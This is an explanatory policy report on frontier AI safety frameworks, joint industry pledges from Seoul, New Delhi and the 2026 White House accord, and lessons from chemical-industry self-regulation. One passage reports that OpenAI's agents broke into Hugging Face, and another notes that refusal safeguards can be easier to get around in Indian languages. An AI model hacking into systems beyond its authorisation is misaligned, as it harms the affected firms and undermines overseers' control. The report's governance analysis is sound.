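On 5 November OpenAI also gave a "Critical" rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two weeks later, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company had also held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.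 OpenAI does sometimes use its discretion in favour of caution, but outsiders learn what it decided only when the company tells them.

### Can a company just change the rules?

OpenAI interpreted a framework that had gaps in it. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed a central promise from its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has put in place measures that keep the risks at an acceptable level. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, it described the policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems", which does not imply that the company would stop training or deployment if its safeguards weren't ready.

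Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model and finds that its safeguards are inadequate. Under the old promise, it had to wait until they were ready. Now it would have to wait only if it had a significant lead, so it could carry on if a rival were a few weeks behind. That condition may rarely apply, because several companies now release models of similar strength within months of one another. Anthropic would also judge the size of its lead itself.

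Anthropic said it changed the policy because more than two years of using it had shown its benefits and shortcomings, and it wanted to keep what worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The best argument for the competitor condition is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones carry on, and may even leave them in the lead. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival had released a dangerous model without them. Its conditions were stricter, though. Among other things, the rival must already have released the model, and OpenAI must be able to confirm this rigorously.

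Critics objected mainly to the timing of the argument. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that if Anthropic's promise had always depended on other companies making equivalent ones, Anthropic could have written that in the first place. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a "massive" change, and insisted that the old policy had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic might later change those conditions.

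The critic is right that the headline promise has no condition about competitors. Under any framework, a company can write a clear rule, follow it for years, and delete it just when it would start to constrain the company. Anthropic's old promise no longer existed after February, so nobody could accuse the company of breaking it from then on.

In exchange, Anthropic's new policy commits it to risk reports, with rules for when outsiders review them, and to a roadmap of safety goals that it publicly checks off as it meets them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones. These commitments make the company's work easier to follow. But reporting that a model is dangerous doesn't prevent its release, and the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to prevent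 dangerous models from being released.

### Where does India come in?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the companies are American, but the list includes South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None is Indian, though the list isn't exhaustive and an Indian developer could have thresholds that METR didn't include. Thresholds like OpenAI's would make little practical difference to a company whose models are far from being able to attack a well-defended operating system. They would start to matter if an Indian developer caught up with the frontier, and Naver and G42 show that companies outside the United States can write them.

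For now, the frameworks that matter most to India belong to foreign companies and mostly don't distinguish between countries. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so one decision covers release in both India and the United States. The company must reassess an existing model if it changes the conditions of release so much that its earlier reports no longer fit. Its examples of such changes are releasing the model's internal parameters, letting users retrain it and adding major new features. They don't include entering a new country. None of the section headings in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework refer to particular countries.

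This is reasonable for most of the dangers on OpenAI's list, because a model that can break into a browser can do it from anywhere. The effectiveness of safeguards is more likely to vary by place, because a model that reliably refuses a request in English may be easier to trick in Hindi or Tamil. OpenAI's framework doesn't require tests in any particular language, so an Indian agency could ask OpenAI whether the 91.5 percent refusal rate holds in Indian languages.

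The framework also gives India no assurance of access to Astra. The same abilities that make Astra dangerous would help an Indian bank or power company find flaws in its systems before attackers do. OpenAI decides who gets access and when, and its September announcement included no rule for sharing access between countries.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Indian law does not require an equivalent, so Indian officials have to rely on whatever OpenAI chooses to publish.

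## How do companies and governments agree joint pledges?

Officials who want more from AI companies than the companies' own frameworks offer usually ask several companies at once. If the companies agree, the result is a joint pledge, a short text that a minister can announce and every signatory can accept. Four pledges illustrate this process: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

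### Who writes the first draft?

Governments usually host the signing, but a company may write the text, as with the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to a conversation at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September 2026, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

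According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), after a conversation about concerns over AI regulation, Mark Zuckerberg approached Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles the big AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with President Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped bring them on board. They signed at a White House lunch the following Tuesday.

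Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, also cites a Politico report in which two people familiar with the meeting said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But both news outlets report that the head of a company covered by the accord drafted it, which he must have done within about a week.

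Whoever writes the first draft of a pledge largely determines which subjects are discussed. The other executives could ask Zuckerberg to tighten a sentence about audits, but they had only a few days and were unlikely to add a new subject, such as when a company should stop training a model.

Governments played a larger part in the earlier pledges. The Biden administration brokered the 2023 commitments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It is less clear who wrote the Seoul text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the text as an announcement on behalf of the British and South Korean governments but classifies it as a proposal from a private-sector company. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the companies made the promises at a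 summit hosted by the governments, which also announced the companies' names.

Smaller developers often take no part in developing the rules. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. They may later have to follow rules that their largest competitors helped shape and that they had no chance to criticise.

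### What gets negotiated away?

Signatories rarely publish their drafts, so outsiders don't see what was cut. But they can compare the final text with the companies' public requests.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece critical of the accord, concludes that it demands less than any of its signatories had demanded in public. The piece cites Anthropic's chief executive, who earlier in September 2026 had called for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and OpenAI, which had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. The accord includes no slowdown or embedded evaluators, and each company finds its own external auditor or evaluator. The conclusion fits Anthropic and OpenAI, whose demands the piece describes, better than it fits Meta, whose chief executive wrote the draft.

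When six rivals must all sign a text, it will tend towards what the least willing of them can accept. Zuckerberg told reporters that this was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". But Microsoft and Amazon, two of the industry's largest companies, did not sign. Both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

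Competition law also limits what companies can promise one another. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Even if the motive is safety, a promise by competitors to slow down together looks much more like the behaviour that antitrust law forbids than a promise by each company to hire an auditor, which takes nothing away from customers.

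Negotiations sometimes weaken a demand without removing it. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the four pledges, but each company sets its own thresholds. In New Delhi, companies said they "aspire to" improve AI for users around the world, and agreed to test "a subset of languages". The Indian government could therefore announce a promise on languages without any company having to name the ones it would test.

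### Why do summits set the timetable?

A summit gives negotiators a deadline that is hard to move. Ministers want something to announce while the press is there, and executives want to appear on stage. After India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments, he invited Prime Minister Narendra Modi to join the company heads for a photograph, according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

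A fixed date for announcing a joint pledge gets the text finished, but it probably also makes it vaguer. If officials and a company still disagree about which benchmark to use two days before the announcement, the quickest solution is to let the company choose.

Summits also provide deadlines for keeping the promises. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and the New Delhi signatories agreed to publish statistics by the next one, in Switzerland. This is sensible because the same companies, ministers and journalists will probably meet again there, and someone can ask a company why it has not published what it promised.

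A deadline of "by the next summit" has meant anything from about six months to a year, because the summits so far took place in November 2023, May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. If a host postponed a summit, companies would get more time, which wouldn't happen if the pledge set a calendar date.

### The four texts compared

The table applies the five questions from the start to each pledge.

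| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who, and for which products? | Seven American companies, later 16 companies in all; mostly models beyond the frontier of the time | 16 companies at first, later 20, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf; frontier models | At least nine companies, four of them Indian; each chooses which AI systems to test | Six American companies; frontier models in training and in use |
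| To do what? | Eight commitments, including red-teaming, security, labels on AI-generated content and research on social risks | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back a model that can't stay below them | Publish statistics on AI use; evaluate AI in more languages and cultural contexts | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee |
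| By when? | At once, until a law covers the same issues | Frameworks by the summit in France, February 2025 | Statistics by the next summit, in Switzerland; no date for the language work | No dates in the text; officials and companies set the first ones in December 2026 |
| What evidence? | Public reports on new models' capabilities and limits | The published framework, with more detail for governments | The statistics; no duty to publish language results | Reports to the board committee; no duty to publish them |
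| What if it fails? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | No penalty |

None of the four pledges includes a penalty for companies that break it. They differ more in what they cover. In Seoul, companies had to name the level of danger at which they would stop. The accord comes closest to this, mentioning cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but it contains no such level.

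The 2023 commitments are the broadest of the four pledges. The New Delhi pledge is the only one that deals with how people use AI in practice, and the only one that an Indian company has signed.

### What did companies promise in New Delhi?

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of promises by companies, at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. They are separate from the declaration that governments endorsed at the same summit (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*).

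Press reports differ on who signed. Hindustan Times lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) names the same nine but adds "among others", so at least nine companies signed. Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*, a news agency story, spells BharatGen and Gnani as "Bharatjan" and "Yani", probably because a reporter wrote down the minister's speech by ear.

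The phrase "among others" in the list of signatories makes the pledge harder to check. If a company other than the nine named publishes no statistics before the summit in Switzerland, only a full list can show whether it broke a promise or never made one.

**Statistics on AI use.** By the next summit, companies will publish "statistical insights" from usage data that they have anonymised, aggregated and "taxonomised". For example, a company might take a million chatbot conversations, remove names and other identifying details, sort the conversations into categories such as "fixing code" or "writing a job application", and publish the share in each category. It can publish the figures itself or, where relevant, contribute them to an international project.

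The Indian Express reports that, under the commitments, the figures should improve understanding of the future of work, support education and workforce policy, allow comparison over time, and help more people adopt AI.

These are good reasons, because governments can't easily get this information any other way. A labour ministry can survey employers about AI, but only OpenAI can count how many people in Pune asked ChatGPT to write marketing copy last month. If that number tripled in a year, officials would have an early hint about which jobs to watch, though usage data wouldn't show whether a company hired fewer copywriters as a result.

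The promise would be more useful if it were more specific. It concerns global AI adoption, so a company could publish worldwide percentages without separate figures for India. It also doesn't commit companies to shared categories. When a teacher in Jaipur asks for help with a worksheet, one company might count the conversation as education and another as writing, so nobody could add up their figures. Comparing figures over time requires at least two rounds of statistics with the same categories, but the deadline covers only one.

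A company could therefore keep this promise by publishing one page of percentages. This required little new from some signatories. Anthropic, for example, had been publishing such statistics in its Economic Index since February 2025.

Companies also promised to evaluate how well their AI works in some under-represented languages and cultural contexts, and to develop new tests with local partners. These partners could be universities or start-ups with good data in, say, Odia or Assamese. Each company can choose its tools, its benchmarks and the AI systems it tests.

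That freedom has some justification. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and good tests don't exist for all of them. If the negotiators had written one benchmark into the text, companies could have trained their models to do well on it, and it might have been out of date by the next summit. Translated tests can also miss what matters locally. For example, a model that answers questions about American tenancy law well in Kannada may still be useless to a tenant in Bengaluru.

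The drawback is that outsiders can't compare the results. If one company scores 90 percent on a school exam translated into Hindi, and another scores 70 percent on hard questions that Hindi-speaking lawyers wrote, the second may well have the better model, even though the first can publicise a higher score. A company could also test only in Hindi, which is far better represented in training data than most Indian languages, and test only its strongest model, even if most Indians use a cheaper one.

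The pledge commits companies to evaluate their models, which a company can do without showing anyone the results. The negotiators could have let companies choose what to test and still asked each one to publish which languages it tested, on which model and with what result, so that companies would have had to defend their choices.

### A turn away from safety?

Neither commitment limits a model's capabilities. A company could release a model that helps novices make biological weapons and still keep both commitments, as long as it delivered its statistics on time. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) nevertheless covered them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments".

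People who worry about catastrophic risks can reasonably see the change in the AI summits' focus as a retreat. Singh describes the change in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays about the New Delhi summit from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on existential risks from frontier AI, and led to government safety institutes and a way of reporting on the science. In Seoul, governments linked those institutes and companies made their safety commitments. The Paris summit of 2025 widened the agenda to the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. By New Delhi, she writes, the focus had shifted "decisively toward diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes".

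The name of the pledges also changed, from "Safety Commitments" in Seoul to "Impact Commitments" in New Delhi. Meanwhile, the models were becoming more dangerous. Less than seven months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

Supporters of the Indian approach would answer that earlier summits considered too narrow a range of risks. The Seoul commitments cover severe risks from the most advanced models and include no pledges on languages or jobs. For a health worker in rural Bihar, a chatbot that gets a medicine's dose wrong in Bhojpuri is a more immediate danger than one that can break into an operating system. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw presented India's strategy as one of democratisation, scale and sovereignty. The Indian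 Express linked the language promise to India's wish to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands.

At the summit, Vaishnaw also called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for placing human safety and dignity at the heart of AI, according to Global Government Forum.

The five American companies that signed the New Delhi text had all signed the Seoul commitments earlier. Nothing in the New Delhi text cancels those commitments, so they still apply, whether or not the companies keep them.

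None of the four Indian signatories signed in Seoul. Of the four pledges, they have joined only the New Delhi one, which does not commit them to do anything about dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi summit was the obvious occasion to ask them for a simple conditional promise, such as to publish a safety framework before releasing a model as capable as the best American ones. Because their models were well behind the frontier, this promise would have placed almost no burden on them.

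The second reading fairly describes what India was trying to do, but the text falls short of that aim too. The language tests are about capabilities, so a company can check whether its model answers exam questions in Marathi without ever checking whether it refuses to write a scam message in Marathi. That gap matters to anyone concerned about neglected risks in India. It also matters to anyone worried about weapons, because a safeguard that works only in English is easy to get around. If the negotiators had included safeguards in the language tests, both groups would have got something they wanted.

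### Does reporting burden small Indian firms?

A practical objection to the statistics is that producing them takes up a larger share of a small company's staff. Suppose two analysts need three months to clean the data, design the categories and check that nobody can be identified. Google could easily spare them, but at a start-up with 40 employees they are 5 percent of the staff, and they could have been improving the product.

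Privacy is also harder to protect in small datasets. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, publishing that 4 percent of conversations are about health reveals nothing about any individual user. But if a start-up sells its model to 30 businesses and only one is a hospital, competitors could use the same figure to estimate how much that hospital uses AI. The start-up would have to merge categories until nobody could recognise a customer, which might make the statistics too broad to be useful.

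Some companies have no data on how people use their models. Sarvam and BharatGen have both released models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't see what people do with them. Meta has the same problem with its downloadable models, but it can report on how people use its own chatbot.

Small firms could meet the New Delhi commitment with little work. The text sets no minimum amount of detail and allows companies to contribute to international projects, so a start-up could submit a few totals and leave the analysis to others. The burden on small firms would become a much more serious objection if a later summit replaced the vague promise with a demanding one, as it probably should for the largest companies. Negotiators could avoid the problem by asking for detailed figures only from companies with more than a certain number of users.

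The language promise may help the Indian signatories. Foreign companies agreed to work with local partners that have datasets and expertise in Indian languages, as companies like Sarvam and Gnani do.

### What is in the White House accord?

Seven months after the New Delhi pledge, four of its signatories (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic) joined xAI and Nvidia in signing a one-page pledge about dangers that the Indian text does not cover. Trump signed it too, but the government promised nothing in return. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document describes its measures as commitments of the companies.

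The accord has four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further requirement that companies ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement responds to a real problem, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

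The other three layers are an internal team, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Their job is to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.

The National Law Review points out that banks and listed companies already manage risk this way. The aim is to keep managers from being the only people who decide whether their own controls work. Bank auditors have accounting standards to audit against, but the accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or what the board committee must do when the auditor finds something serious. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the government appoints no common auditor.

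The auditor also checks only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed a filter to catch half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and it caught half, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended, and the board would have to decide whether half was enough.

AI Central objects that the 308-word document uses "should" throughout and that every signatory already operates all four layers. The first objection is slightly unfair, because the document ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The second seems doubtful, because in December the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, which suggests that not all of them already had both.

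It is also unclear how far the accord reaches beyond the six. The text refers to "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models. Crowell & Moring point out that few companies train such models but many more deploy them, and it remains to be seen whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

### What has happened since the signing?

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders include the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Crowell & Moring reported that the group had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at the start of February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the group had adopted its charter.

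The accord doesn't assign any federal agency to supervise it, but the task force has begun to do some of that work. On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines, starting with the end of December for hiring auditors. The end of January is the deadline for the minimum standards and the target for the first board reviews. The companies also agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams and announce how they would implement their internal controls. CNA lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, among those at the meeting.

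These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September. For example, anyone can ask OpenAI on 1 January who its auditor is. But the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have little to audit at first. The board committee's first review could fall on the day the standards are due. The committee could then confirm that a company has written standards, but it would be too early to tell whether they work.

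The auditors' task may have grown. The White House says the companies will hire them "to monitor model safety", which seems broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. The signatories could clarify this by publishing what they have asked their auditors to do.

Congress could make some of the accord's commitments compulsory. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Crowell & Moring find many of its principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. If the bill passes, companies that did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, could face similar duties.

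## Why do companies sign, and when do they comply?

Some good reasons for signing a pledge give a company no reason to comply with it. Signing requires almost nothing of the company at the time, but compliance can later mean months of testing or a delayed release. The chief executive decides once whether to sign, while the people who build the product decide with each new model how much of the pledge to keep.

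### What does a company get from signing?

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. Polls by the American chemical industry showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). So when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole industry's reputation suffered. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found such codes only in industries that the public or government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. AI companies have the same problem, since a break-in by one company's AI agents can bring new rules for all of them.

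A shared code can also make a careless company look careful, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without the code, each company would respond to a scandal in its own way, and outsiders could tell from the response which ones were serious. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

Signing also gives executives access to officials. The New Delhi signatories posed for a photograph with the prime minister, and a lunch accompanied the White House accord. Signing may also lead to government contracts. Mohanty suggests that India could link public procurement to voluntary commitments and allow only companies that adopt its guidelines into regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision.

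A company that helps write a pledge may also influence the law that follows. Lawyers have found many of the accord's principles in a bill before Congress. A law requiring an external auditor costs little for a company that already has one and may cost its competitors more.

Finally, a company may sign hoping to avoid a law. Mohanty describes a "tacit understanding" that the Indian government is watching how well self-regulation works and will introduce binding rules if it fails. The prospect of binding rules gives companies a reason to comply as well as to sign, at least while they believe the government would act.

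### When does compliance pay?

A simple model separates the two decisions. A company keeps a costly commitment when

c < pL + b

where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that someone discovers a breach, L is what the company loses if that happens, and b is any benefit that only companies that comply receive.

Suppose a company has promised to test its chatbot in ten Indian languages. The tests would cost ₹50 million, but a customer would pay ₹10 million extra for a chatbot with proof of testing. If outsiders found out that the company had skipped the tests, it would lose ₹200 million in cancelled contracts. Complying is more profitable than skipping the tests if 50 < 200p + 10, where p is the probability that outsiders would find out, so p must be above 0.2.

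If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, the company is better off breaking its promise. It saves 50 by skipping the tests and gives up only 30 (an expected loss of 20 plus the bonus of 10).

Halving the cost of the tests would lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.075, and doubling the loss would lower it to 0.1. A bigger bonus would also lower it, but only if companies that skip the tests don't get the bonus. If the customer paid the extra ₹10 million to every signatory, b would be zero and the threshold would rise to 0.25. Most of the benefits of signing, such as the photograph and the meeting with the minister, also go to a company whether or not it does what it promised.

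Vague wording makes a breach less likely to be discovered, because people can't identify a breach without knowing what would count as one. If a company promises only that "We invest in safety", there is almost no chance of discovering a breach, however many inspectors a government hires.

The model can also show when a company signs. After signing, the company will choose the cheaper of keeping the promise, at a net cost of c − b, and breaking it, at an expected cost of pL. It therefore signs if the benefit of signing, s, is greater than the lower of these two costs.

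| Benefit of signing (s) | Chance of discovery (p) | Cost of keeping the promise (c − b) | Expected cost of breaking it (pL) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | Signs and breaks the promise |
| 30 | 0.3 | 40 | 60 | Doesn't sign |
| 45 | 0.3 | 40 | 60 | Signs and keeps the promise |

Better checking moves a company from the top row to the middle row, so a pledge with strict checks may achieve more even with fewer signatories. This is a problem for a government that wants to announce many signatories at a summit.

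### What does the model leave out?

Some managers keep promises because they believe in them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical against its commercial interest, a decision that is hard to explain by fear of discovery alone.

If a company skips a promised test, the engineers who would have run it know, and they can object, resign or talk to a journalist. That raises p, and it also raises L if the company then struggles to hire.

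How much a company loses by keeping a promise also depends on its competitors. A two-week pause in training does a company little harm if every rival pauses too, but may do it great harm if one of them releases a better AI system in the meantime. Anthropic used this kind of argument when it dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026. Its decision also showed that a company can rewrite a promise before breaking it, an option missing from the model.

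The loss may also fall on other companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the loss when self-regulation fails. If the company in the example bore only 50 of the 200, it would comply only if p were above 0.8.

Supporters of self-regulation would add that members of a group influence one another without formal penalties. Executives feel embarrassed in front of their peers, new values spread, and companies learn cheaper ways to do what they promised. The American chemical industry relied on all three, so its record is a good test of whether they are enough.

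### How did Responsible Care work?

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990. Every association member had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices.

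The codes set out what companies should do but not what results they had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled anyone for falling short.

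King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and compared that with its actual emissions, so that a large plant didn't look bad just because it was large. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

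The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so the industry's bad reputation could hurt them most. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same branch. This fits the "smoke screen" theory, though dirty firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, a result that was statistically significant in the simpler analyses but disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

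Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction that Responsible Care did not cause. To judge whether a commitment led to an AI company's safety improvements, readers likewise need to know what companies that didn't sign were doing.

### Did later studies agree?

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms join because they find it hard to cut pollution, and more effective if they join because they were going to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* criticised King and Lenox on this point and argued that some of the production data behind their estimates were unreliable.

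The study addressed this problem by looking at a company's other plants. If local officials in New Jersey put pressure on Dow Chemical, for example, the whole company might join Responsible Care. That pressure wouldn't directly change pollution from Dow's plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the study's final estimate was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

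The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest that the programme helped.

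The model plausibly explains why one programme could fail on pollution and succeed on accidents. An explosion is hard to hide and destroys the company's own equipment, so both p and L are high. Extra emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never notice. If this is right, AI companies will work harder to prevent an agent from breaking into another firm's computers than to prevent bad medical advice in Bhojpuri, because nobody counts cases of such advice.

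Responsible Care also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, then less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. So members could get the benefit they had joined for without polluting less.

### What changed when outsiders began to check?

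King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The association adopted part of this idea in 2005, when it began requiring members to get certification from independent auditors.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants, inside and outside the programme, between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically detectable effect of certification on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

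One likely reason is that a company with high emissions could still pass the audit. The auditors checked whether it had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explained in a 2013 draft, but they didn't set a limit on emissions. The auditors under the White House accord have a similarly narrow task.

American laws and regulations had also expanded to cover 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to the same draft. By the time audits began, plants outside the programme had to do much of the same work, which left less for certification to improve.

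King still thinks outside checks matter. In a Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argued that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry had both. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Chemical companies that failed an audit had no equivalent regulator to receive the results.

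Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in having few companies, which makes it easier to notice one that isn't doing its share. In most other ways it is closer to early Responsible Care, because each company sets its own targets and largely reports on itself. Economists studying chemical plants could measure both Responsible Care members and non-members because a law required them all to publish their emissions in the same form. AI companies have no equivalent duty, which is one reason outside assessments of their compliance rely so heavily on what they choose to disclose.

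### India's election code of 2019

India has tried a voluntary code with some of the companies that now sign AI pledges. On 19 March 2019, a few weeks before a general election, the Election Commission met representatives of social media companies and their trade body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India. The code took effect the next day.

Accounts differ on who proposed the voluntary code. The Election Commission of India's history of the election, *Leap of Faith*, says the Commission "pitched for self-regulation" at the meeting. But *Facebook convinced poll panel to settle on a voluntary code* (Ananth and Bhardwaj, 2021) reports that leaked Facebook documents show the Commission had wanted strict rules and Facebook persuaded it to accept a voluntary code. The Intersection's *How Facebook jumped without a hoop* adds that Facebook used the trade body to promote its view.

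Both accounts could be true if Facebook had changed the Commission's mind before the meeting. Employees writing internal documents may exaggerate their influence, but former government officials confirmed to the reporters that the Commission had wanted strict rules. This is unusually direct evidence that a company supported a voluntary code to avoid a binding one.

Parts of the code were very loosely worded. In the Press Information Bureau's *Voluntary Code of Ethics* (2019), the companies promise that they "will endeavour to" give users access to election information "where appropriate". But they also made a precise promise to process reported violations of Section 126 of India's election law within three hours, according to Deccan Herald's *Social media platforms present voluntary code of ethics*. Section 126 bans certain kinds of campaigning in the last 48 hours before polling ends.

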